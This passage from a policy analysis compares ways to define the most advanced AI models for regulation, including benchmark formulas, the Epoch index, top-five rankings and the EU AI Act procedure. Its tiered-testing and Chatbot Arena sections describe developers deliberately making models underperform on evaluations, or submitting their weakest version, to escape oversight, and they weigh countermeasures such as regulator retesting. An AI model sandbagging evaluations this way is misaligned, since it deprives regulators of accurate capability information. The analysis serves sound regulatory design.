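### How far the order holds

The study's second annex measures how much disturbing the data changes the ranking. It uses Kendall's tau, which compares the order of every pair of models before and after. A tau of 1 means every pair kept its order, and 0 means as many pairs flipped as stayed. The 33 models form 528 pairs, so a tau of 0.91 means about 23 pairs flipped.

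| Disturbance | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|
| Random noise of 2.5 points on every score | 0.97 |
| Random noise of 5 points | 0.91 |
| One benchmark removed | 0.91–0.93 |
| Two benchmarks removed | 0.80–0.88 |
| 20 of the 33 models removed | 0.98 |
| 30 of the 33 models removed | 0.81 |

The annex gives two values for noise of 10 points, 0.72 and 0.82, without indicating which is right. The paper concludes that the method is robust enough in practice, but calls the tests preliminary.

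These figures support the ranking as a whole. A legal threshold, however, depends only on the order close to the reference model, where the gaps are tiny. Mistral Large is 0.05 below GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B is 0.12 above it. Independent noise of 2.5 points on each benchmark, the mildest disturbance in the annex, shifts a model's score with a standard deviation of about 0.13, which is enough to move either model to the other side of GPT-4o. According to the study, even this is more noise than ordinary changes in prompting would cause. But two extra points on GPQA-diamond alone would lift Mistral Large over the threshold, and its developer would have a strong reason to ask for a retest.

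The underlying results also contain clear errors, which the study partly acknowledges. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, came third from the bottom because it kept running out of tokens before submitting anything. Llama 2 7B, a small and old model, is listed at 0.733 on MATH-level-5, ahead of o1-preview at 0.730, which is almost certainly wrong. The study offers the table as a demonstration, and it is fair to judge it as one. But the averages, spreads and weights in the formula all come from these 33 rows, so an error in one row misplaces that model and also shifts the scale for all the others.

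### Tiered testing and deliberate underperformance

The study proposes testing in tiers, with illustrative cut-offs, to avoid wasting money on running every benchmark on models that are obviously far behind. A developer first runs MMLU-Pro, and a model that scores below 65% goes no further. A model that passes takes GPQA-diamond and MATH-level-5, with cut-offs of 40% and 45%. Only models that pass this second tier take the remaining tests, including the expensive agent benchmarks, and receive an overall score.

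The first tier removes 19 of the 33 models. The text isn't entirely clear on whether the second tier removes models that miss either cut-off or only those that miss both. If missing one is enough, 11 models go on to the full calculation; otherwise, 13 do. The same nine models are covered either way, so on this data the tiers save work without changing which models are covered.

They could change the answer for a model with uneven scores. A model with 0.64 on MMLU-Pro, 0.60 on GPQA-diamond, 0.95 on MATH-level-5 and 0.97 on HumanEval would score about 2.48 overall, well above GPT-4o, but the first tier would already have excluded it.

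The tiers also make cheating easier. A developer that wants to escape the rule can make its model worse at the tests, or can test a good model carelessly. The study has several answers:

- Low scores damage a developer's reputation, since customers read the same benchmarks.
- The regulator should forbid training on the test questions in either direction, and could detect it through statistical analysis or whistleblowers.
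- Detailed instructions leave little room for careless testing on question-and-answer benchmarks. The model reasons step by step and sees no worked examples, and most results are the average of three runs.
- If the regulator gets much better results with the method the developer claims to have used, the regulator's results count.
- The regulator may keep hidden test sets.

The reputational answer is the weakest because it works only if customers see the same scores as the regulator. Without lying, a developer could advertise results from a heavily tuned setup and submit results from the plainer setup that the official procedure calls for. The regulator's right to retest is a much stronger answer, although the regulator would need staff, money and access to the model. The authors concede that careless testing is harder to rule out on agent benchmarks, where scores depend heavily on the harness.

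The tiers strengthen the incentive to underperform on benchmarks. Under the formula alone, DeepSeek-V3's developer would have to lose about 26 points on GPQA-diamond to bring the model's total below GPT-4o's. With the tiers, losing 12 points on MMLU-Pro is enough, and the model never reaches the later tests. An authority could reduce this problem by setting the early cut-offs much lower, but it would then have to test more models in full.

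### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The JRC formula needs a result for every model on the same four tests, but developers and testers choose different benchmarks and drop old ones as models improve. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the compute estimates, publishes an index designed for such incomplete data. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines scores from 41 benchmarks into one capability score per model.

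Its method comes from item response theory, a branch of educational testing that compares students who sat different exams. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it to AI models in work that Google DeepMind funded and some of its researchers co-wrote. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

predicted score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

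C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which describes how sharply scores rise as capability increases. The predicted score is 50% when capability equals difficulty. The fitting procedure uses only the scores as input and searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that minimize the total squared error between predicted and actual scores.

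The paper fixes WinoGrande, an old and easy benchmark, at difficulty 0 and slope 1. GPT-4, with an estimated capability of 1.60, should then score about 83% on it, and GPT-5, at 2.65, about 93%. On a benchmark with the same slope and a difficulty of 2.65, GPT-5 would score 50% and GPT-4 about 26%. The harder test separates the two models better, so results on hard tests have the most influence on the capability estimates of strong models.

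Models that took several tests link those tests. If one model took tests 1 and 2 and another took tests 2 and 3, test 2 makes the two models comparable. The paper fitted 179 models and 38 benchmarks from 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the number there would be if every model had taken every benchmark. Epoch AI gives a model a value only if it has at least four benchmark results. It sets its published scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150, and the scale has no maximum.

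Ho and colleagues checked the index against an outside measure, the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete. Their capability estimates explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that length, while single benchmarks explained a median of 62%. That is a respectable result for a method that uses no information about compute or release dates.

Epoch has changed how it estimates uncertainty. In the 2025 paper, an error bar showed how far an estimate had to move before the overall fit became 5% worse, which doesn't correspond to a probability. The current index, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, adds Bayesian modelling, which produces a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of one best value. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes the procedure for versions limited to one field, such as mathematics. Epoch typically takes 1,000 plausible sets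 of benchmark difficulties and slopes, and for each set re-estimates a model's capability from ten random resamplings of its scores. The middle 90% of the resulting 10,000 estimates form the uncertainty interval.

A regulator could use such an interval, but the rule would have to state how. If the threshold is 150 and a model's estimate is 149, with an interval from 146 to 152, the model is covered under a rule that requires only that the interval reach the threshold, but not under one that requires the whole interval to be above it. The JRC formula gives no interval, so a score of 0.94 against a threshold of 0.99 looks more certain than it is.

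If a law used the ECI, a company's legal status could change without the company changing anything. Epoch estimates all the values together, so testing one model can slightly shift another's value. A rule could avoid this by freezing one edition of the index. The index also uses each benchmark's average score, because answers to single questions are often unavailable, so splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its weight. Developers' own reports may also favour their models, and Epoch tries to dilute this bias by running tests itself and collecting scores from independent leaderboards.

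### Rating the questions instead of the models

In the JRC's collection, Burden and colleagues recommend another way to measure capability, the Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe) procedure. They use it to decide whether a model is general-purpose under Article 3(63), which is a lower bar than being among the most advanced, but it could also be used for an indexed trigger.

ADeLe uses a language model to rate how much each question demands of several mental abilities, following written rubrics that human reviewers have checked. A question might need little searching for information but a lot of logical reasoning. The set has more than 16,000 rated questions. To measure an ability, testers group the questions by level of demand and find the level at which the model being tested succeeds half the time. They discard questions that demand more of some other ability, so that a failure in reading doesn't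 count as a failure in reasoning. Burden and colleagues start from fourteen abilities and keep four: attention and search, comprehension and expression, learning and abstraction, and quantitative and logical reasoning.

One objection to averaging raw benchmark accuracy is that benchmarks differ in difficulty, so going from 90% to 99% isn't the same achievement as going from 30% to 39%. The JRC formula corrects for the average and spread of each test but remains a weighted sum of accuracies, so the objection applies to it. It applies less to the ECI, which estimates difficulty explicitly.

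The three methods differ most in what their numbers refer to.

| | JRC formula | Epoch index | ADeLe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | The same four benchmark scores for every model | Any available benchmark scores, at least four per model | Answers to separate questions, each with a rated difficulty |
| Meaning of the number | Distance from the average of 33 models | Position on a scale shared with other models and benchmarks | Level of demand at which the model succeeds half the time |
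| What can shift it later | A new table of models | Any new test result | New ratings or rubrics |

Because an ADeLe level describes how demanding the questions are, testers can replace worn-out benchmarks and keep the same scale. This would help a rule that has to compare this year's frontier with last year's. If a drafter took o1's average of 5.33 as the reference point and allowed a margin of one level, the threshold of 4.33 would cover o1, o1-mini (4.44), and a distilled DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters (4.40).

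Burden and colleagues would also like to define the levels by the share of people who can answer a question, so that level 3 means a question one person in 1,000 can answer. Legislators could easily understand such a scale, but it is hard to build near the frontier because confirming that one person in 100,000 can answer a question takes about 100,000 volunteers. They suggest extrapolating from easier questions and recruiting experts for the hard ones, so the scale would have the least evidence at the levels that matter most to an indexed trigger.

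### Does one number capture "most advanced"?

The JRC formula and the ECI both assume that a single general factor explains most of the differences between models. Good evidence supports part of this assumption. In the study's data, the first principal component accounts for 69% of the variation, and the next two for 18% and 6%. Ho and colleagues found that one capability value per model predicts scores fairly well, explaining an average of 81% of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 results.

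Some of the remaining variation is systematic. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on a programming benchmark, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test that uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the opposite pattern. In the JRC study's table, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks third on MMLU-Pro but only around eighth on MATH-level-5.

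In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption on a much larger scale, with more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard of open models. They compared six possible structures behind the answers by measuring how often each gave a higher probability to a correct answer than to a wrong one, on answers held back from the fitting. A single general factor did so 90% of the time, and a general factor plus a separate one for each benchmark did so 95% of the time. Separate factors with no general one also reached 95%, but explained less well why results on different benchmarks are correlated. The best account is therefore a general factor plus specialities on particular benchmarks. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues also found that gains from larger size on one benchmark can go with losses on another.

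Many of those 4,000 models are modified copies of a few originals, and few are near the frontier, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a dozen leading models. The single factor is likely to work worse there, because much of its success comes from separating strong models from weak ones. Among models that are all strong, the general differences shrink and specialities account for more of the remaining variation.

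Hobbhahn and his co-authors also worry that the dominant factors in benchmark scores may not be stable or easy to interpret, because the mix of models and benchmarks changes so fast. Earlier studies found anywhere from one to three such factors. They ask for a fuller analysis of what their component measures. Their robustness tests don't settle whether it is stable, because removing models at random from a table leaves the same kinds of models in it. A better test would fit the formula to one year's models and check whether it ranks the next year's sensibly.

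Specialised dangerous capabilities are a harder problem for the assumption than other specialised skills. The JRC basket has no benchmark devoted to cyberattacks or biological weapons. The ECI's general pool has almost none for cybersecurity, so Epoch had to add 34 to build a separate Cyber ECI. On that scale, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released to selected organisations in April 2026, about seven months ahead of the trend (90% interval: three to thirteen months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (interval: one to five months).

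Being ahead of the cyber trend doesn't make Mythos Preview a narrow specialist, since it could also be ahead in everything else. But its case shows how much can happen in a field that a general index barely measures. An early version of the model had a Cyber ECI but too few ordinary benchmark results for a general one, so a rule tied to the general index would have had no figure for it.

Even "cyber" may be too broad a category. Epoch found clear evidence of a jump in exploiting known software weaknesses, but much less evidence of one in finding new weaknesses. The maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, got one minor vulnerability and four false alarms from the model.

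A hypothetical model trained mainly on the life sciences might score 0.70 on MMLU-Pro, 0.60 on GPQA-diamond, 0.30 on MATH-level-5 and 0.60 on HumanEval. It would rank fourth against the study's 33 models on GPQA-diamond, whose questions cover biology, physics and chemistry. But its total would be 0.41, far below the threshold, and its low mathematics score could end its testing in the second tier. Epoch AI likewise warns that highly specialised models may get low index values despite being very capable in their field.

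A single general score can be defended for narrow models, because the Act is about general-purpose models and a model that is strong only in biology may not be one. If it is, the Commission can still designate it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The score is harder to defend for a broadly competent model that is slightly behind the leaders overall but ahead of them in one dangerous field. The outcome for that model depends on whether "capabilities that match or exceed" refers to its whole capability profile or to any single capability, which the definition doesn't specify.

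If drafters want to cover such models, they could set several thresholds, such as one each for general ability, cyber and biology, and cover a model that reaches any of them. Each threshold would need its own reference point and enough benchmarks to support it. Epoch will calculate a domain value from as few as two benchmarks. Adding thresholds also makes it more likely that a model is covered by mistake. If measurement error gives a model a 5% chance of wrongly crossing each of three thresholds, and the errors are independent, the chance that it wrongly crosses at least one is about 14%.

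## Ranking the top few models

A regulator using a capability index must still choose a reference model or a margin in points. A rule could avoid that choice by covering the top few models, say five, regardless of the gaps between their scores. This would also set how many models count as the "most advanced" in Article 3(64) of the EU AI Act, which gives no number.

### The case for a fixed number of places

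If an agency has the budget for five full evaluations, the law could cover the top five models. By contrast, Kumar and Manning forecast that 6 to 29 new models will cross their indexed compute threshold in 2026.

A ranking rule also needs no threshold score, because it uses only the order of the models. Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models and combines the results into a score called the Intelligence Index, gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 53 points in its September 2026 edition and 57 in its 27 October edition, after changing the tests (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A legal threshold of 50 points would have needed a new figure after that change, while a top-five rule could have stayed the same.

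The rule also keeps up with the frontier without amendment. The formula that Hobbhahn and his co-authors propose needs a new reference model every six months. Under a ranking, a stronger model becomes covered on the day testers score it, and the weakest covered model drops out.

A ranking also limits the damage from one wrong figure. In the invented country, a false rumour about one training run exempted Alder, the strongest model on sale there. If the rule instead covered the three released models with the most compute, the rumoured model would displace only Cedar, the weakest of the three, and Alder would stay covered.

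### The same models on three scales

This assumes that everyone agrees on the order of the models, but the order depends on what the regulator ranks by. The table compares recent models on the three available scales. Epoch AI is the source for the compute estimates and for the Epoch index values, which are as of 1 September 2026. The index values for the two newest models are the exception and come from Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The last column has Artificial Analysis' September scores.

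| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Epoch index | Intelligence Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | no estimate | 166 | 53 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | no estimate | 164 | 53 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | no estimate | 162.5 | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | no estimate | 161.6 | 51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | no estimate | 161.1 | 47 |
| Grok 4 (xAI, 2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 146.9 | not in the published top six |

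The two capability indices agree on the top two models and roughly on the next two. They differ on fifth place, which matters most for a top-five rule. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 ranked fifth on the Intelligence Index, with 48 points. On Epoch's index, 18 models ranked above the previous version, Muse Spark 1.2. Meta would fall within a top-five rule based on the Intelligence Index and probably well outside one based on Epoch's.

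Closed models released in 2026 have no known compute estimates, mainly because their developers don't publish the figures, so a regulator ranking models by compute would have to rely on models from 2025. Grok 4 would come first, although more than fifty models, including later ones from xAI, now score higher on Epoch's index. The newest models may well have used more compute than Grok 4.

Even with complete figures, a compute ranking could place a weaker model above a stronger one. Epoch AI judged that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February. It reasoned that post-training gave better returns, so OpenAI did as much of it as it could on a smaller model. If so, a compute ranking would place GPT-4.5 above GPT-5, and a rule with room for only one of them would have covered GPT-4.5. On capability, Epoch AI scores GPT-5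 at 150.0 and GPT-4.5 at 137.6, a gap of more than ten months at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

The ranking also depends on the subject tested. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software engineering index, below Fable 5.1's 167.

By November 2026 both companies had newer models. Artificial Analysis ranked Claude Fable 5.2 first and GPT-6.2 Astra second, with GPT-6.2 Astra five points above GPT-6 Astra (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Hong (2026) notes in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the same two models lead Epoch's index. But in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as cybersecurity, biology and finance. A rule covering the top two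 or more models would treat these two alike, so the disagreement over first place would not affect it.

New tests can also reorder models that haven't changed. In late September, Claude Sonnet 5.5 was second on the Intelligence Index with 56 points, ahead of GPT-6 Astra. After the October revision, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6 Astra second and Sonnet 5.5 no higher than fourth. Rescaling or shifting every score equally doesn't affect a ranking, but replacing the tests can change which models the law covers.

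### How quickly the order changes

GPT-4 led Epoch's index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, the lead changed hands 17 times by June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

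The lead changes less often when it is counted by company instead of by model. Epoch AI's values show the same 17 successive leaders, ending with Claude Fable 5. The lead passed to a different company in nine cases, and a company overtook its own model in eight. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ever held the lead.

The rankings changed even faster in autumn 2026. On 27 October, Artificial Analysis reported that Anthropic and OpenAI held all of the top five places. A day later Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place with a score of 59, as PYMNTS reported in *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices*. Within three weeks Fable 5.2 had overtaken it with 65. On 17 November, Gemini 4 Carbon was third with 60, Claude Opus 5.5 was fourth with 59, and GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were tied for fifth with 57. Astra was the only one of September's top five models still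 in the top five. On 18 November, Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, had narrowly passed Carbon.

Many of the differences behind these changes are smaller than the uncertainty in the scores. The median new leader on Epoch's index scored about two points more than the model it displaced, while the 90% intervals around the leaders' scores are mostly three to seven points wide. The top of the table of 1 September looks like this:

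| Place | Model | Epoch index | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
| 2 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| 4 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |
| 5 | GPT-5.6 Terra | 158.9 | 156.4–161.4 |
| 6 | GPT-5.5 | 158.7 | 156.4–161.5 |
| 7 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 |

A top-five rule would cover GPT-5.6 Terra and exempt GPT-5.5 because of a gap of 0.19 points. If the errors in the two scores were independent and normally distributed, each would have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and the difference between them would have one of about 2.2. The probability that Terra is the stronger model would then be about 54%. The errors are not fully independent, because the index uses the same estimates of benchmark difficulty to score both models. Part of the error therefore cancels out in the difference.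 Even if this halved the standard deviation of the difference, the probability would rise only to about 57%.

A drafter could respond by covering every model whose interval reaches the fifth-placed score. That would be fairer to models near the cutoff, but on these figures it would cover 11 models instead of five, and the number would change whenever the intervals did. The rule would lose its main attraction, a constant workload.

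Another remedy is to draw the line at a visible gap in the scores. In the table, 2.2 points separate the fourth model from the fifth, so a top-four rule would have been much easier to defend than a top-five one. But within days, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 scored above all seven models, which moved the gap to between sixth and seventh place. A law that drew the line at the gap would have to give someone the job of finding it.

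### Models or developers

One company can fill several places. In the August data, OpenAI had five of the eight highest-scoring models and Anthropic had the other three. If Epoch's values had applied from each model's release date, OpenAI's models would have held all five places in a top-five rule for the five weeks after it released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026. Anthropic's Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, would have been covered for seven days.

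A company that releases three close variants of its best model can push a rival's model off the list, which relieves the rival of its obligations. The public might lose more than either company, because a safety institute would test nearly the same model three times and leave the rival's untested.

Ranking developers by their best model prevents this. On the same data, the first eight would be:

| Place | Developer | Best model | Epoch index |
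|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 |
| 2 | OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 |
| 3 | Moonshot | Kimi K3 | 157.3 |
| 4 | Google | Gemini 3.7 Flash | 157.1 |
| 5 | Alibaba | Qwen 3.8 Max | 156.4 |
| 6 | xAI | Grok 4.6 | 156.2 |
| 7 | DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 155.2 |
| 8 | Meta | Muse Spark 1.2 | 155.2 |

Anthropic and OpenAI lead everyone else by more than four points, and they would have been in the top five throughout the preceding year. Third and eighth place are only 2.2 points apart, less than half the width of Kimi K3's interval. Between 31 July and 13 August 2026, the top five would have changed membership five times, and Google would have been out of it for eight days.

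There are good reasons to regulate companies however the state of the art is measured. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a frontier AI law should apply to large developers instead of particular models. Some risks don't come from any one model, such as the theft of algorithmic secrets or an employee sabotaging a company's internal safety systems. Powerful products increasingly combine several models with other software, so the ability that worries a legislator may not be in any single model. Small models can also be strong. OpenAI's o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding a few months after o1 came out, though its training probably used less than 10^26 FLOP.

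Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger would be something like a company's total annual spending on AI research or on compute. They do not propose a ranking, but a drafter could rank developers by that amount, and accountants are used to checking such figures. Spending would still be a proxy, because it measures how much a company is trying to do. A company with one efficient team could build a leading model on a budget that left it out of the top five.

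Ranking companies by their best model stays closer to capability, but the rule must also specify which of a company's models are covered. Covering all of them would put the same duties on a cheap model built for routine tasks as on the flagship. Covering only the best would exempt a company's second model even if it were stronger than a rival's covered one. In August, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been exempt with a score of 161.1, while Qwen 3.8 Max would have been covered with 156.4. Covering every model from a listed company that scores at least as high as the lowest-ranked listed company's best model would fix this, but the number of covered models would again vary.

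### Which versions count as one model

A ranking has to define what counts as one model, and developers sell their products in more and more versions. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 as the same underlying model, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Fable has strong safeguards against misuse, and approved organisations can apply for Mythos. If the two count separately, one training effort takes two places in the ranking. If they count as one, someone must decide which version's score to use, and the less restricted version is likely to score higher in the fields most relevant to the law.

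Testers may not be able to supply that score. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* explains that Anthropic did not release Mythos 5 publicly, so independent evaluators could not test it. Fable 5 was available, but its safeguards blocked some test questions. An evaluator could count a blocked question as a failure or send it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis used this fallback to score Fable 5, and Opus 4.8 handled roughly 8% of the tasks. The score therefore measures the combined performance of two models, a small example of the problem Ball and Ramakrishnan describe.

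Users can also choose how much computation a model spends on each answer. Artificial Analysis gave Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 at its highest effort setting and 35 at its lowest, one point below Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 5.5. The setting can change the order at the top too. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that Fable 5.2 leads only at its maximum setting, and that one step below that it ties with GPT-6.2 Astra at 62. The news site Aigazine reports that Epoch uses each model's strongest result across all settings. That would also be a sensible default for a law, because it gives one entry per model and leaves developers no reason to offer a weak setting for the regulator to test.

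Successive versions can also be closely related. *A week of new models*, from the newsletter aicentral, describes GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's first model built on a newly trained base since GPT-4.5, and the GPT-5 versions in between as extra post-training on one shared base. At the end of March 2026, four of the five leading models on Epoch's index were GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro. Counting models on the same base as one would have brought Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 into the top five. But a regulator can't tell from outside which models share a base, and the extra training can matter a great deal. GPT-5.4 Pro scored more than eight points above the original GPT-5 on the index.

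### How many places, and for how long

A legislator who limits a rule to the top five models is also choosing, perhaps without realising it, how far behind the leader a covered model can be. In the August data the fifth model was 3.6 points behind the leader, or about three months of progress at Epoch's trend. At the end of 2025 it was 4.8 points behind, or about four months. If many companies caught up with the leader, this gap would shrink, and the rule would exempt models almost as capable as the leader. If one company pulled far ahead, the rule would still cover four models that posed little of the risk it was written for.

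When a rival releases a better model, people go on using the old one, and it keeps any dangerous capabilities it had. So a rule would have to keep a model covered for some time after it dropped out of the top few, especially for duties such as reporting incidents. The table applies different retention periods to a top-five rule on Epoch's index as of 13 August 2026, again using the September values and the models' release dates.

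| Place kept for | Models covered | Developers covered, if the rule ranks developers |
|---|---|---|
| No extra time | 5 | 5 |
| Three months | 10 | 8 |
| Six months | 16 | 9 |
| One year | 26 | 9 |

A top-five rule with a one-year retention period would have covered 26 models. The workload would vary even without retention, because a regulator has to start work on each new entrant. In the year to 13 August 2026, 21 models entered the top five. Kumar and Manning forecast a median of 15 for their compute line, but their count excludes modified versions of existing models, which this one includes.

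Ranking developers avoids most of this growth. Companies drop in and out of the lower places, but the same few keep returning, so a year's retention covers only nine companies, the eight in the earlier table and the Chinese company Z.ai. It also gives companies some certainty, because a company on a list of nine can assume it will still be there next quarter. With a ranking of models, a developer can't know before training whether its model will finish in the top five, since that depends on what rivals release. A short list of developers with long retention is probably the better design, even though it no longer covers exactly five models.

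### Rankings by users' votes

User preferences are an alternative to benchmarks for ranking models. On Chatbot Arena, a website run by the organisation LMArena, a user types a question, reads replies from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site calculates ratings from the wins and losses, much as chess federations do. This method looks well suited to a legal ranking because it produces an order, and because the questions come from the public instead of a fixed test that can become too easy for models.

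Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Chatbot Arena let some large developers test many unreleased versions in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4. Choosing the best of many results inflates a rating even when all the versions are equally good. If each rating has a random error with a standard deviation of s, the highest of two is on average about 0.6s too high, the highest of ten about 1.5s, and the highest of 27 about 2s. Singh and colleagues also entered two identical copies of one model, and four other models ranked between them.

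"The Leaderboard Illusion" also found unequal access to data from Chatbot Arena. Google and OpenAI had each received around a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models together had received about 30%. Developers can use that data to tune a model to the kinds of questions the site's users ask. In one of the paper's experiments, such training improved results by up to 112% on a test resembling the site's.

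LMArena rejected the study's main conclusion. It replied that its policy on testing unreleased models was public and open to all developers, and that the ratings it published belonged to models people could use. It also objected that the simulation behind the inflation estimate treated versions of different quality as equal, and it disputed the figures for open models. However, it accepted a recommendation to change how often each model appears and said it would design a new method. Shortly before the study came out, it had tightened its policies because Meta had entered a version of Llama 4 that was tuned to please users and differed from the public release.

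Part of LMArena's answer is correct. Users keep voting on a model after its release, and if the site calculated the model's rating only from those votes, the advantage from private selection would disappear. A company can also legitimately test several versions and release the best. But the Llama 4 episode suggests that voters partly reward an agreeable style, which has little to do with the abilities that frontier laws target.

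Companies now want to rank high because customers read the list, but a ranking that triggered audits and reporting would also give them a reason to rank low. A company near the cutoff could test ten versions in private, enter the one with the lowest rating, and then release a better one under a similar name. Among other remedies, Singh and colleagues propose banning developers from withdrawing results once they have submitted a model, and setting a public limit on private versions, which they suggest should be three per developer. Both rules would help prevent this too, but a regulator would also need to require that the version tested is the version on sale.

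## Leaving the decision to a government body or legislature

The main argument for the fourth approach is that a competent official would probably notice the mistakes that the other three can produce. A compute threshold can exempt a strong distilled model. The benchmark formula put DeepSeek-R1 near the bottom of its table because the model kept running out of tokens. A top-five list can change when the testers change the tests. On this view, no formula should be final, and a body that answers to the public should decide which models a rule covers.

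An official with discretion still has to know where the most advanced models stand, but can weigh compute, scores and rankings together and discount whichever is misleading in a given case.

Existing laws and proposals give government bodies different parts of the decision. The European Commission can classify an individual model. In the United States, the director of an intelligence agency decides whether a model passes a secret test. A California department advises the legislature on a definition, and a bill in Congress would let a Commerce Department official raise a fixed figure. Only the European system bases a model's status on how it compares with competing models.

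### The European procedure in order

The developer starts the process. Under Article 52 of the EU AI Act, a company whose model has high-impact capabilities must notify the Commission without delay, and no later than two weeks after the model meets that condition or the company learns that it will. In practice, the presumption at 10^25 FLOP usually determines when companies notify, because a company planning a large run can estimate its compute in advance. Developers file through EU SEND, which the Commission describes as a confidential platform.

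The developer may attach arguments that its model is an exception because it presents no systemic risk. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, so the obvious argument is that the model lacks them. The Commission's guidelines allow arguments based on a model's capabilities, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). The developer bears the burden of proof. If its arguments are not "sufficiently substantiated", the Commission must reject them, and the model remains classified as presenting systemic risk.

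The deadline makes this hard to prove. A company planning a run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP knows before training starts that the model will pass the threshold, so it must notify then and send its arguments with the notification. It has no benchmark results yet, so it has to forecast them. If it forecasts a score of 145 on Epoch's index, where GPT-6 Astra had 166 in September 2026, the new model would be about eighteen months behind at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year. That seems a strong case, but the Act doesn't specify how far behind is enough. The Commission also has confidential notifications from other developers about their own models, which the company can't see.

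The Commission can classify models without the developer's help. If it learns that a developer should have reported a model, it may designate that model. It may also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of high-impact models, on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from a scientific panel of independent experts. *Recital 113* of the Act's preamble, as reproduced by DATUREX, describes these alerts as an addition to the Commission's own monitoring through its AI Office.

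Annex XIII of the Act lists the criteria for designation, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, training compute, benchmark results, the types of input and output, the number of users and the model's reach in the European market. The Annex presumes that a model's reach gives it a high impact once its developer has made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the Union. A popular model well behind the leaders could therefore qualify, so designation on these grounds would not help to locate the frontier. The criterion on inputs and outputs refers to the state of the art for each type, and gives biological sequences as an example. That would help the Commission to identify a specialised model that a general capability index undervalues.

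A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months, and again six months after each refusal. The request must contain objective, detailed and new reasons. Falling behind the frontier should count as one, because a model that was among the most advanced in 2025 may be ordinary by 2027. But Article 52 gives this right to developers of designated models and doesn't mention those whose models entered the class through notification. Read literally, it gives models that enter under the compute presumption no equally clear way to leave the class.

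The Commission must publish a list of the models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The list needn't include the models' scores or compute.

### What the Commission has done so far

It is unclear whether the Commission has designated any model or published the list. An unofficial website claims the Commission made three designations in May 2026, but no official document appears to support this. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026. Its announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, describes a scientific panel of 60 experts that had recently met for the first time, so the panel's alerts are unlikely to have led to any designation before the summer.

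Under Article 51(3) of the AI Act, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, the European Commission "shall" amend the thresholds, including the 10^25 figure, "when necessary" for them to reflect the state of the art. This is a duty, but the Commission judges when it arises. In its 2024 questions and answers, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the Commission wrote only that it "may" update the figure. At that time, it counted a handful of companies developing models with systemic risk. Any change would need a delegated act, a type of secondary law that the European Parliament and the Council of member governments can block within three months, or six if they extend the period.

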